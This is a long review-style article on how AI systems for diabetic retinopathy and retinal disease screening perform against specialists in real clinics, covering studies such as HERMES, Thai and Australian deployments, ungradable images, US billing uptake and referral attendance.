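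The CONSORT-AI guideline calls for reports of AI trials to describe how people interact with the system and analyze error cases, according to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*. However, a 2025 review outside eye care, *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, found that none of its included studies reported whether the AI's recommendations led to any errors.

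The 2021 article *Evaluation Framework for Successful Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* recommends the easier option of counting how often clinicians change their decisions, instead of judging whether those decisions are appropriate. That count alone would not be enough, because it would not separate corrections from new errors. The roughly 1,170 changes in the ReVision study included about 830 corrections and 70 new errors.

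A planned trial could provide better evidence on referral. Its 2026 protocol, *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Screening for Patients With Diabetic Retinopathy and Age-Related Macular Degeneration*, has doctors in family medicine and geriatric clinics decide whether to refer patients either with AI output or from the photograph alone. The investigators could measure over-reliance in real referral decisions if they ran the software on the photograph-only group's images without showing doctors the results, and had specialists examine a sample of the patients who were not referred.

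## AI referral decisions checked against specialists on real patients

Researchers need to know how reliable an AI is with a practice's own patients and scanners to judge whether an optometrist who rejects half of its recommendations is relying on it too little or responding sensibly to its errors. Several studies have compared AI decisions with those of specialists on real patients.

### HERMES: scans from high-street opticians

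In Britain, most referrals for retinal disease come from community optometrists, many of whom now own an OCT machine. Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2025) report the HERMES study in *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals*. The study recruited patients whose optometrist suspected retinal disease, and combined a randomised trial of remote review by hospital clinicians with a separate test of an AI's accuracy.

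In the trial reported in *Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), 13 practices referred patients in the usual way. Another 13 uploaded the scan and clinical findings to a hospital, where an experienced clinician reviewed every case and replied within 48 hours. The main benefit was in urgent referrals. Under usual care, 24 of 38 did not need to be urgent, compared with 1 of 27 under remote review. Completely unnecessary referrals were uncommon in both groups (10 of 125 under usual care and 2 of 124 under remote review), so the effect on those was inconclusive.

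The AI did not contribute to this benefit. According to *Teleophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals*, the published protocol by Han, Liu and colleagues (2022), the researchers recorded the AI's decision for each scan, but nobody acted on it. HERMES therefore shows how good the AI's advice would have been, but not how optometrists would have responded to it.

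The AI was Octane, developed by Moorfields Eye Hospital and Google DeepMind. Digital Health's *DeepMind AI system ‘able to identify eye diseases and make referrals’* (2018) reported that it recommended the right referral more than 94% of the time in its original test. With scans from high-street practices, Octane could process images from only 204 of 396 participants (51.5%). It supported OCT machines from two manufacturers, and even then 30% of the images had an unsuitable size or format.

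The software could not use many of the files, even though the study had already excluded patients without a good-quality scan. A service using this version of Octane would still have needed people to review almost half of its patients, and an optometrist whose machine it did not support would have had no AI advice.

### Right by its rules, wrong by clinical judgement

For the main comparison, two expert graders reviewed each patient's images, vision, age, symptoms and medical history, and a senior retina specialist settled disagreements. Against this reference standard, Octane had a sensitivity of 96.4% (95% confidence interval 92.4 to 98.7) and a specificity of 20.0% (8.4 to 36.9). It recommended a hospital visit for nearly everyone who needed one, but also for four out of five people who didn't.

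Sharma and colleagues then compared Octane's decisions with what its preset referral rules required. They did this after seeing the main results, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a planned analysis. The table shows the only set of patient counts that fits the published percentages and confidence intervals.

| Octane's decision (204 patients) | By clinical judgement | By its preset rules |
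|---|---|---|
| Referred, and needed referral | 163 | 191 |
| Referred, but did not need it | 28 | 0 |
| Not referred, but needed it | 6 | 4 |
| Not referred, and did not need it | 7 | 9 |

By its own rules, every one of Octane's 191 referrals was correct. By clinical judgement, 28 of them were unnecessary.

The two standards differ because some eye diseases do not need hospital care. Octane identifies signs of disease, then bases its referral on the most urgent condition it has detected, as WAEH's *Artificial intelligence as good as top experts at detecting eye diseases* explained in 2018. The later version of the trial protocol, Moorfields Eye Hospital's *Tele-opHthalmology-enablEd and ARtificial Intelligence-ready referral pathway for coMmunity optomEtry referralS* (2023), also counts a referral as unnecessary if the patient has a disease that an optometrist can safely monitor, usually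 dry macular degeneration.

If a patient has early dry macular degeneration, good vision and no new symptoms, an AI could detect the disease correctly and apply a rule that refers it, while a clinician would leave the patient with the optometrist. Cases like this probably account for many of the 28, although Octane also made some diagnostic errors. Its sensitivity for the graders' diagnosis was only 68.1%.

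If the rules are the problem, developers may be able to change them without retraining the part of the system that reads the scan. For example, they could stop the system from automatically referring patients with dry macular degeneration. But Octane received only the scan, so no rule could take account of a sudden change in vision or a patient's wishes.

The choice of standard also changes which optometrists count as under-relying on the AI. One who overruled any of those 28 referrals would be under-relying according to the AI's preset rules, but rejecting wrong advice according to clinical judgement. Clinical judgement is the better standard for patients because it reflects whether a hospital visit would help them.

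Octane's advice added little for these patients. An optometrist had already suspected disease in all 204 of them, so a high share, 169 (83%), needed a referral. Octane made the correct referral decision for 170 patients, one more than if everyone had been referred. When Octane recommended a referral, the chance that the patient needed one rose only from 83% to 85%. Its specificity would probably be higher among all the people who come in for a routine eye test, since many of them have healthy retinas that don't look suspicious.

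### Octane compared with optometrists and hospital experts

The table compares Octane with the clinicians in the trial. The two human groups' sensitivities for all referrals are calculated from the published counts.

| | All referrals: sensitivity | All referrals: specificity | Urgent referrals: sensitivity | Urgent referrals: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital experts reviewing remotely | 98% | 94% | 96% | 99% |
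| Community optometrists | 97% | 41% | 74% | 79% |
| Octane | 96% | 20% | 74% | 90% |

The hospital experts' decisions were clearly the most accurate, which is what matters to someone choosing between their service and Octane. The experts also knew each patient's history, so they may not have been better than Octane at reading the scans themselves.

Sharma and colleagues conclude, from very few patients, that Octane was about as accurate as community optometrists for urgent referrals. In the practices that referred as usual, the published percentages imply that 8 of Octane's 12 urgent recommendations were wrong, as were 10 of the optometrists' 16. The confidence intervals for these error rates run from about 35% to 90%, so the study could easily have missed a large difference in either direction.

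The figures imply that Octane recommended urgent referral for 37 patients, 20 of whom needed it. It did not recommend urgent referral for 7 of the 27 patients who needed it. Dismissing its urgent recommendations would therefore have been dangerous, as would relying on it to catch every urgent case.

HERMES recruited its patients between 2021 and 2023, when Octane was already several years old. The results do not apply to newer systems that accept more kinds of scan or use different rules.

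### When specialists re-read the same photographs

AI has compared more favourably with specialists in diabetic retinopathy screening. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) tested a Google system at nine primary care sites in Thailand's national programme between December 2018 and March 2020, in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*. The system gave a result and a referral recommendation immediately, and regional retina specialists re-read every image as a safety check. Other retina specialists then determined the reference standard.

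The AI detected more of the retinopathy severe enough to threaten sight than the regional specialists did, with a sensitivity of 91.4% compared with 84.8% (P = 0.024). Its specificity was 95.4% and theirs was 95.5%, so the rate of false alarms was almost the same.

These results do not fully show who was right when the AI and the specialists disagreed. The published sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value imply that about 160 in 1,000 patients had sight-threatening disease. The AI missed about 14 of them and the specialists about 24. The AI was therefore right in at least 64% of their disagreements about patients with the disease, with the minimum occurring if the two never missed the same patient.

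However, a specialist looking at a photograph does not know which patients have the disease. Among every 1,000 patients, the AI would flag and the specialist would clear between 11 and 24 who have the disease. The same could happen with 1 to 39 healthy patients, depending on how often the AI and the specialist raised the same false alarms. A specialist who overruled a positive result might therefore usually have been right or usually have been wrong. Finding out which would require a count of each kind of disagreement, not separate accuracy scores for the AI and the specialist.

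The AI's reported negative predictive value of 95.5% is also doubtful, because its sensitivity and specificity at this prevalence would give about 98%. The lower figure would mean more than twice as many missed cases among the patients the AI cleared.

A 2023 study of Indigenous Australians, *Validation of a deep learning system for the detection of diabetic retinopathy*, found an even larger advantage for AI. It compared a system with one retina specialist, using a three-person panel as the reference standard. For retinopathy worse than mild, the AI's sensitivity was 98.0% and the specialist's was 87.1%, so a single specialist checking the software against a photograph can miss disease that the software detects. The AI's specificity was slightly lower (95.1% compared with 97.0%).

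Specialists may form a poor opinion of the AI referrals they receive even when the software is accurate on the photographs it grades, because it also refers patients whose images it can't grade. This can send many people to hospital unnecessarily. The 2025 review *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a study, apparently the Thai one, in which the AI judged more images ungradable than the specialists did. An expert panel judged that only 58% of 409 referred images needed referral.

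### Re-reading only the positive results

Having specialists re-read every image is safe but saves them no time. Stanford University's screening programme, which began in 2019, tried to reduce this work by using IDx-DR. Primary care staff took the photographs, and the software gave the first result. Retina specialists re-read the positive images but not the negative ones, and a patient counted as positive only if a specialist confirmed the disease.

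In *AI-Human Hybrid Workflow Enhances Teleophthalmology for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2023), Dow, Khan and colleagues compared the results with in-person examinations by a retina specialist.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95.5% | 60.3% |
| Specialists alone | 69.5% | 96.9% |
| AI, then specialists re-read positives | 95.5% | 98.2% |

The second reading removed nearly all the false referrals. Judging from the percentages and their confidence intervals, the AI alone wrongly flagged 23 of 58 patients without referable disease, and only 1 of 55 remained wrongly flagged after the second reading. Specialists also reviewed images that the software could not grade, which raised the share of screening visits with a usable result from 63.5% to 95.6%.

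The unchanged sensitivity needs more caution. A patient counted as positive only if both the AI and a specialist found disease, so the combined sensitivity could not exceed the specialists' own on the same patients and readings. The combined figure was 95.5% and the specialists' was 69.5%, so the two must come from different patients or different readings. The AI's positive result may have made specialists look more carefully, but this comparison can't show that.

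The estimate of the AI's sensitivity was also based on only about 22 patients with disease. People with a positive result have more reason to attend an examination than people with a negative one. If they were overrepresented among those examined, the AI's sensitivity would look too high and its specificity too low. Such overrepresentation may partly explain why the same product had a specificity of 90.7% in its 2018 trial and only 60.3% at Stanford.

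In a larger study, *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) found the expected loss of sensitivity. They used 6,904 fundus photographs that three retina specialists had graded, and calculated what would happen if a specialist read only the images that the AI flagged. For diabetic retinopathy, the specialist would read no more than 8% of the images, but sensitivity would fall from 91.7% to 88.4%, or about three more missed cases in every 100 patients with the disease. A programme short of specialists might accept that trade-off, particularly if it also checked a sample of the images that the AI did not flag.

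A second reading also delays the result. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program* reports that about 12% of Stanford patients referred after the two-step process attended the university's eye institute, compared with 35.5% of those referred by the AI alone. Reducing false referrals does not guarantee that more people with disease receive care.

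### A second scan for macular oedema

Another AI can also do the second check by reading an OCT scan. This could help with diabetic macular oedema, because screening programmes that rely on photographs refer many people who don't have it. In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong published a test of this approach (summarised in HealthDay, 2026).

The researchers first ran the AI system in silent mode, where its output did not affect care. In 603 patients with diabetes, it had a sensitivity of 98.8% and a specificity of 90.7%. They then randomised 276 people whose photographs suggested macular oedema. Everyone in the control group was referred automatically. In the other group, referral depended on both the photograph and the AI's OCT report.

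The reported percentages fit the following numbers of patients.

| | Photograph only | Photograph and AI-read OCT |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 139 | 137 |
| Referred with macular oedema | 43 | 41 |
| Referred without macular oedema | 96 | 13 |
| Not referred, no macular oedema | 0 | 83 |

HealthDay appears to have swapped the two groups' prevalence figures, but this makes almost no difference to the results.

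The share of referrals that were false fell from 69.1% to 24.1%. Carter (2026), in *AI-OCT system cuts unnecessary diabetic eye referrals in clinical trial*, calls this a 45% reduction, but the drop is 45 percentage points. The number of unnecessary referrals fell further, by about 86%, from 96 to 13 in groups of almost equal size.

None of the 83 people in the AI-OCT group who were not referred had macular oedema. But the group included only 41 true cases, so a system that misses as many as 8% of cases could still have detected all of them by chance. The silent-mode test, where sensitivity was just below 100%, is a better guide to what a large programme should expect.

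This trial is stronger evidence than HERMES that AI can reduce unnecessary referrals, because the AI's output affected who went to the specialist. But the control group had no second stage, so the trial supports combining OCT with AI without showing how much the AI contributed. Some of the benefit must have come from having an OCT scan, and a trained person reading the same scans might have done as well.

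The difference in tasks may partly explain the contrast with Octane's specificity of 20%. The Hong Kong system had the fairly clear task of detecting macular oedema. Octane had to detect many diseases and also determine which of them needed hospital care, from the scan alone.

### Results that depend on the clinic and the product

In a Brussels study, Berrada, Crenier and colleagues (2026) found that AI screening for diabetic retinopathy was highly accurate in ordinary hospital care. Staff in an endocrinology clinic photographed patients without dilating their pupils. In 353 of the 405 patients screened, the system had a sensitivity of 88.9% and a specificity of 98.7%, which means that about 13 in 1,000 people without referable disease would get a false alarm.

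The study used one retina specialist as the reference standard, so it counted every disagreement between the AI and the specialist as an AI error. If the specialist missed disease in some photographs, as the specialists in Thailand and Australia did, some of the AI's apparent false alarms may have been correct. The main analysis also left out 52 patients. If a clinic had to refer or re-examine all of them, its staff would see far more unnecessary referrals than they would expect from a specificity of 98.7%.

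An AI system and a specialist can agree completely and still both miss disease if they see only the same photographs. A 2026 Italian study, *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, also used one ophthalmologist as its reference standard. It did not grade macular oedema because the photographs could not show it reliably, so its accuracy figures are no evidence that a negative result rules out macular oedema.

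One product's results are also a poor guide to another's. An American team tested seven algorithms from five companies on the same 311,604 images, taken from 23,724 veterans between 2006 and 2018. HealthDay (2021) reported sensitivities from 51.0% to 85.9%, which means the most sensitive algorithm missed about 14 in 100 cases and the least sensitive missed about 49. Pearson reported in *Eye AI performs unexceptionally in clinical settings* (2021) that human graders were more accurate than six of the algorithms and tied with the seventh.

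Negative predictive values ranged only from 82.7% to 93.7%, which makes the algorithms look more alike than they were. Most of the people an algorithm clears don't have the disease, so even an algorithm that misses half of all cases can have a fairly high negative predictive value.

The seven algorithms are now old, and the eight systems in the 2025 London comparison were generally more sensitive, but their false-alarm rates still varied widely. That comparison used a platform for testing several systems on the same screening images. Eyes On Eyecare's *Study demonstrates accuracy of new platform for comparing AI-based DR screening systems* (2026) notes that the English programme produces more than 12 million images a year. With this kind of testing, a health service that has its own image archive can compare products on its own patients' images before buying one.

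### Which kinds of distrust are justified

It is reasonable to distrust any AI at a new site until someone has tested it there. Octane scored 94% in its original test but was unable to process almost half of the patients in HERMES. Running a system silently on a few hundred patients, as the Hong Kong team did, would reveal that kind of failure before it affected anyone. In the same study, specialists could examine a sample of the patients the AI cleared.

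Clinicians have better reason to distrust particular outputs than to distrust the whole system. An optometrist using Octane would have had good reason to question a routine referral for a disease that optometrists can monitor. The optometrist should also have questioned advice not to refer a patient with suspicious signs, because 6 of the 13 patients Octane did not refer needed a hospital visit. By contrast, the negative OCT results in the Hong Kong trial deserved considerable trust, at least for macular oedema.

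In the results from Thailand and Australia, specialists missed more serious retinopathy than the AI did, so it would be wrong to assume that specialists generally read photographs better than the software. If the software flags sight-threatening disease and one specialist sees none, asking a colleague or examining the patient is safer than cancelling the referral.

Frequent false alarms are not a good reason to ignore positive results. At Stanford, the AI wrongly flagged about 40% of the examined patients who did not have referable disease, but a specialist's second look corrected almost all of those errors.

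## What happened when AI screening entered clinics

Besides the AI's accuracy, a patient's route through a clinic depends on whether the software can use the photograph, what the clinic's rules require when it can't, and whether staff act on the result. Researchers have studied these factors by observing clinics, interviewing staff and counting insurance claims. In the deployments they describe, equipment and referral rules changed patients' routes more visibly than trust in the AI did.

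### Eleven clinics in Thailand

The first detailed account of AI eye screening in use came from Thailand, which had about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied nurses at 11 clinics trying out a Google system for detecting diabetic retinopathy. They visited regularly over eight months to watch screenings and interview staff, while a separate study measured the system's accuracy.

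Before the clinics had AI screening, a nurse photographed the patient's eyes and made a first assessment, and an ophthalmologist, usually elsewhere, decided whether to refer the patient. Nurses emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks and typically got answers one to two weeks later. Some sent suspicious photographs by instant message, but replies still usually took days. Most nurses felt able to recognise retinopathy but could not judge its severity. One told the researchers, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it."

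The AI was supposed to give a result in under ten minutes. According to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), an MIT Technology Review article, it sped up screening when it worked, but it rejected more than a fifth of the images. The developers had trained it on high-quality images and designed it to reject any below a set standard, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

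When the system rejected a patient's images, staff told the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if no one had seen signs of disease. This was hard on people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they believed the photographs showed healthy eyes and the trip was unnecessary. They sometimes lost time trying to retake or edit a rejected image.

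It is unclear how often the nurses were right. Their ability to assess photographs varied, and in the 2018 American trial, 10 of the 33 patients who got no result had referable disease, so sending everyone with an ungradable image home would have been unsafe. The nurses were objecting to a rule that patients should be referred when the AI gave no result. This was not under-reliance in the usual sense, because the AI had given no advice about disease for them to reject.

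Slow internet connections also caused delays because the system sent each image to remote servers for analysis. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that her clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours. Some clinics had to reschedule appointments, according to *Adding a human perspective to AI*, NZ Optics' summary of the research.

NZ Optics also reports that some nurses discouraged patients from taking part in the study because they worried about the time, travel and cost an on-the-spot referral would involve. Their concern was about what would happen after a result, so it does not show that they doubted the AI's readings. Their advice still changed some patients' route through care before the software had analysed any images. If nurses mostly discouraged the patients who would have found travel hardest, the study would understate the hardship that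 automatic referrals cause in ordinary use.

Trust between colleagues was also a problem. Several nurses said that doctors at their clinics dismissed their assessments, and they hoped to use AI results to prove themselves right. "They don't believe us," one said. Beede and colleagues report this as a benefit that nurses expected, but did not observe it themselves. It could also have a drawback, because a doctor who ignores a nurse's opinion but accepts the same opinion from software is likely to side with the software when it wrongly contradicts the nurse.

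The researchers changed the rule for ungradable images during the study. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the original protocol automatically referred patients with such images. Under the amended protocol, an eye specialist first reviewed the images alongside the patient's medical records to check that a referral was necessary. Beede says this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, but gives no figures. The amendment changed only the workflow and did not require the AI to accept more images.

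In the larger Thai accuracy study of 2022, Raumviboonsuk and colleagues report that 2,412 of 7,651 patients (31.5%) were referred, some of them still because of ungradable images. Yuan and Lee (2022) point out in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* that the study's graders were retina specialists but the Thai programme's regular graders are not, so a routine service might not perform as well. They call the expected benefits, such as less work for graders and better attendance, "implied but unproven".

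*Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries*, a 2023 review, found only three studies of how AI screening worked within an active clinical service. It also noted that Google had funded all its own published research in Thailand and India. Use has grown a great deal since then, and Google Research now reports more than a million screenings with partners in India, Thailand and Australia. That total does not show how many images the system rejects today or how nurses respond to it.

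### How ungradable images affect referrals

Referring every patient with an ungradable image can greatly increase a specialist's workload. Suppose 10% of 1,000 patients have referable disease and the AI performs as it did in the 2018 trial. If it can grade every patient's images, it refers 171 patients, of whom 87 (51%) have the disease. Now suppose it can't grade the images of 200 patients, disease is equally common among them, and the clinic refers them all. Referrals rise to about 337, of whom 90 (27%) have the disease.

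The specialist in this example sees almost twice as many patients and finds three more cases. In practice, disease may be more common among patients with ungradable images, because they tend to be older and to have had diabetes for longer. The specialist would then find more cases among the extra referrals, but most of those referrals would probably still be unnecessary.

The share of ungradable images varies widely between clinics. MDedge reported that in a deployment at Temple University, 42.5% of images were ungradable at primary care sites, where medical assistants took the photographs, compared with 14.5% at specialty clinics, where a trained photographer took them. Differences between patients may explain part of this gap, but training probably matters too.

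The room and equipment also affect whether images can be graded. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) reports that uncontrolled lighting and power problems left 26% of images ungradable. After the team set up darkrooms, strengthened the equipment and made it easier to position patients, 95.6% were gradable.

Two other reports give lower figures. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of a cheaper handheld camera at eight American primary care sites, with drops to dilate the pupils where necessary. *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) describes a deployment in which 93.6% of screenings succeeded and few patients needed drops.

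| Setting | Share without a usable image or result |
|---|---|
| Thai clinics, Beede and colleagues | More than 20% of images |
| Temple University, primary care | 42.5% of images |
| Temple University, specialty clinics | 14.5% of images |
| Public health settings, before changes | 26% of images |
| Public health settings, after changes | 4.4% of images |
| Handheld camera, Abràmoff and colleagues | 4.2% of patients |
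| Primary care, Atta | 6.4% of screenings |

These figures are only roughly comparable, because some count images and others count patients, and each system has its own quality standard. But they suggest that a clinic can often sharply reduce its ungradable images without changing the AI, by improving the lighting, training the staff or dilating the pupils. These changes would not have helped with the HERMES scans that Octane could not process because of their size or format.

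A developer could also reduce rejections by lowering the quality standard, but the AI would then give results on images that may not show enough of the retina. An early Australian deployment illustrates this risk.

### Two Australian deployments

In *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Scheetz, Koca and colleagues (2021) tested a system that worked offline, which avoided the connection problems of the Thai clinics. Between March 2018 and May 2019, staff screened 236 patients at two hospital diabetes clinics in Melbourne and three clinics for Aboriginal people in Western Australia. The system printed a report with a referral recommendation while the patient was still there.

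Staff referred 28 patients because of new findings, including ten for diabetic retinopathy and nine for ungradable images. As in Thailand, the referrals for ungradable images resulted from a rule. Australian guidelines call for a referral whenever staff can't see the retina.

Human graders later found that 33 patients had ungradable or missing images. The AI classed only four of them as ungradable. It classed 22 as having referable retinopathy, perhaps partly because the researchers counted any patient with an ungradable eye as positive. It classed the other seven as not having referable retinopathy. Some of those seven may well have had healthy eyes, but trained graders considered their images too poor to judge.

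After patients had received the AI's result, two certified graders read every image as a research check, and retina specialists settled their disagreements. They found one patient whose referable disease the AI had missed. Under the study's protocol, researchers telephoned any such patient and advised them to see an optometrist or ophthalmologist.

Scheetz and colleagues report no case in which clinic staff overrode the AI, but this may have had little to do with trust. In interviews, staff said they knew too little about the retina to discuss abnormal findings confidently with patients, so many of them would have had no basis for disagreeing with a result. Screening staff also said they would have more confidence in the system if a clinician confirmed its results. The researchers interviewed only eight people, including three nurses and two endocrinologists, and counted how often a theme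 came up instead of how many people raised it.

Staff generally found the software easy to use and liked getting an immediate report. They complained mostly about related tasks, such as transferring images from the camera, photographing patients with small pupils, and obtaining consent for the research. Screening staff most wanted a single-step process, and doctors most wanted a clear referral pathway.

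The AI also performed differently in the two kinds of clinic. These counts follow from the published percentages.

| | Melbourne diabetes clinics | Aboriginal health clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with referable retinopathy | 11 of 152 (7%) | 21 of 51 (41%) |
| Sensitivity | 11 of 11 (100%) | 20 of 21 (95%) |
| Specificity | 129 of 141 (91%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Positive results that were right | 11 of 23 (48%) | 20 of 29 (69%) |

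The AI wrongly flagged healthy patients more than three times as often in the Aboriginal clinics, but its positive results were more likely to be correct there because the disease was much more common. A nurse who judged the system by how often specialists confirmed its referrals would probably have trusted it more there, despite its lower specificity.

Scheetz and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower specificity. Patients at the Aboriginal clinics were older, and many of the misclassified images were of poorer quality. The developers also trained the AI only on images from Chinese adults, so differences in retinal pigmentation may have had some effect. The camera is another possible cause, because specificity was just 53% with a camera model used at only one of the Aboriginal clinics. The study had too few patients to separate these explanations.

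A later Australian trial used a camera with built-in AI, which should have removed the need to transfer images. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence-based diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Joseph, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 863 participants at five sites, including general practices and diabetes clinics, between August 2021 and June 2023. The AI classed 13.4% of images as ungradable, compared with 15.6% for human graders. Patients with ungradable images still received a referral, so image quality continued to affect who went to an eye specialist.

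In this trial, 85% of care providers were highly satisfied with the system, but the AI missed about 16% of referable disease. A practice would not normally find out about these missed cases. The trial's abstract does not report how often clinicians checked or overrode a result, which would be better evidence of how much they relied on the AI than their satisfaction is.

### The New Zealand pilot

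*Implementation of artificial intelligence in healthcare in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Dobson, Jin and Whittaker, 2026) describes a pilot that had problems at almost every stage. The aim was to screen more Pacific people, who have low screening rates, by taking cameras to seven primary care practices in Pacific communities. Lay health workers (kaiāwhina) learned to take the photographs, and AI was meant to help grade them and identify patients who needed early follow-up.

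The article is the project team's own account. Its three authors took the problems the team had raised at steering group meetings over 18 months and sorted them into themes. They did not survey staff or count how often anyone accepted or rejected AI advice, so the article helps identify what went wrong but does not measure trust.

Image quality affected patients most directly. If a photograph was too poor for the AI to assess, the patient might have to return for another session, which undermined the project's aim of making screening more convenient. The early sessions were highly stressful, and the health workers needed several weeks of on-site support before they felt confident.

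The team also doubted whether the AI suited the people it was meant to serve. They tested two commercial products on existing New Zealand images and found problems related to retinal pigmentation, even though one product's developers had used New Zealand data. The article does not give error rates, so the size of the problem is unknown. Caution based on these test results is reasonable and should not be mistaken for general resistance to AI.

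Clinicians and other staff had mixed reactions. Some feared that AI would eventually replace them, and others expected extra work because of their experience with earlier computer systems. Some felt the change was happening without enough consultation. Staff also worried about who would be liable if the AI made a mistake, and there were tensions between staff groups that were unrelated to AI. Dobson and colleagues want organisations to move beyond "defensive attitudes about clinical expertise" and treat AI as a safety net. But a clinician who worries about liability may be responding sensibly to unclear rules, and trusting the software more would not make those rules clearer.

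Much of the delay came from old computer systems. Some could not share images with other parts of the health service, and staff had to enter each patient's next screening date by hand. New Zealand also uses its own grading scale, which does not match the American and British scales that most commercial products use. Even a clinician who fully trusted the AI would have faced these obstacles. The team was still working on them in June 2026.

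### What American billing data show

The United States has had a billing code for automated reading of retinal images since January 2021. *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in the US* (Shah, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) tracked the code among 4,959,809 people with diabetes in TriNetX, a database of patient records from 62 healthcare organisations. *Clinicians are under-utilizing this AI-based DR screening system*, from Eyes On Eyecare, reports 3,440 claims for AI screening among 154,136 claims for diabetic eye imaging between 2021 and 2023, or 2.2%. These counts appear to come from the TriNetX study.

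Sources disagree about what another widely repeated figure, 0.09%, measures. *Doctors rarely use AI-assisted screening to detect diabetic retinopathy*, a news report, describes it as the share of eye exams that used AI, but Eyes On Eyecare describes it as the share of all adults with diabetes. The second reading is much closer to the published counts, since 3,440 is about 0.07% of the people in the database.

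AOP's *Slow uptake of AI systems for identification of diabetic eye disease* (2024) reports that Shah and colleagues call the use of AI screening "nascent". Abràmoff and colleagues, some of whom work for the manufacturer of LumineticsCore, call that product the fastest-growing medical AI by patient use. Both descriptions can be true, because use can grow quickly from a very low level. The counts end in 2023, so they do not measure use today.

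A claim shows that a practice used the software, but not whether anyone followed its advice, so the 2.2% does not measure the share of clinicians who trust AI. A missing claim could mean that the doctor distrusted AI, had no camera, had never heard of the product or sent the patient straight to an eye clinic.

The low use of all retinal imaging also suggests that distrust of AI is not the main explanation. Even if each imaging claim was for a different person, only about 3% of the people with diabetes in the database had imaging. Doctors who wanted retinal photography but distrusted AI could have sent the images to human readers, yet few patients had images read by a person or by AI. Many of the patients without imaging may have had their eyes examined in person.

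Money is a more obvious obstacle. In 2023, the national payment was $40.28 for an AI reading, compared with $29.14 for a doctor's reading and $17.35 for a reading by other staff. AI paid more per patient, but a practice also had to buy a camera and connect the software to its records. At a hypothetical camera price of $10,000, the practice would need almost 250 AI readings to recover that sum, before paying for staff or software. That might take a small practice years. Modern Retina's *Study examines the use of AI-based detection of diabetic retinopathy* likewise lists awareness, cost-effectiveness and integration as areas that need improvement.

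These obstacles are greatest in poorer clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute slow adoption there to the original system's cost, the space it takes up and the work it adds. Their handheld camera is meant to solve these problems, but it photographs less of the retina, and sensitivity was 81.5% compared with 87.2% for the original system. They calculate that the cheaper system would still find more people with disease if clinics used it to screen at least 1.07 times as many patients (87.2 ÷ 81.5).

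Installing AI can increase the number of people who get their eyes examined. HCPLive reported in 2023 that the share of patients who had an annual eye exam rose from 65.2% to 72.8% in clinics that used IDx-DR in a Stanford programme. Other changes at the clinics may have contributed. Researchers could find out how much distrust matters by studying why staff at practices with a camera and working software don't use them for some patients.

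### Evidence of harm to patients

To show that over-reliance harmed a patient, investigators would need to establish that the AI was wrong, that a clinician followed it but would otherwise have acted differently, and that the patient was worse off as a result. None of the deployments described here recorded all of this. Scheetz and colleagues report one missed case but no resulting injury. Dobson and colleagues name automation bias as a risk but do not describe an instance of it.

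*A “Do No Harm” Novel Safety Checklist and Research Approach* uses the Thai deployment as an example of AI that reduced the quality of care, citing the rejected images and what happened to the patients affected. Their needless journeys and lost wages were real harms, but the quality standard and the referral rule caused them, so they do not show that a clinician wrongly trusted an AI diagnosis.

The handheld camera trial shows how a dangerous error could occur without automation bias. The AI missed 14 of 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease. Expert readers viewing the same photographs missed all 14 and nine more, mainly because the damage lay outside the camera's view. A clinician who checked the AI's results against these photographs would probably have cleared those 14 eyes too. The trial reported no adverse events, and none of the 14 eyes qualified for immediate treatment. But participants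 also had OCT scans and wider photographs, which patients in an ordinary practice would not usually get.

These studies documented no injuries, but this is weak evidence of safety because most were too short to detect one. Scheetz and colleagues telephoned referred patients after three months but did not follow everyone the AI had cleared. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that without treatment, about 11% of the patients their AI flags would have moderate or worse vision loss within one year, and about 35% within three. Health services could look for such harm by linking AI screening results to eye clinic records over several years and checking whether people who lost sight had earlier screened negative.

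## Whether patients attend after an AI referral

Screening protects a referred patient's sight only if the patient sees the specialist. Referral uptake, the share of referred patients who attend the specialist appointment, is also the closest researchers have to a behavioural measure of how patients respond to AI. Clinicians can examine an image and overrule the software, but most patients can't judge a retinal image, so they accept or reject the result mainly by choosing whether to attend.

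Attendance is a poor measure of trust, however, because so much else affects it. Patients who believe the result may stay at home because the hospital is two bus rides away or they would lose a day's pay, while others may doubt it but go because a nurse booked the appointment and they got a text reminder the day before. *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI* (2025), the protocol for a trial in American community clinics, lists lack of insurance, cost, transport and scheduling among the obstacles to eye screening.

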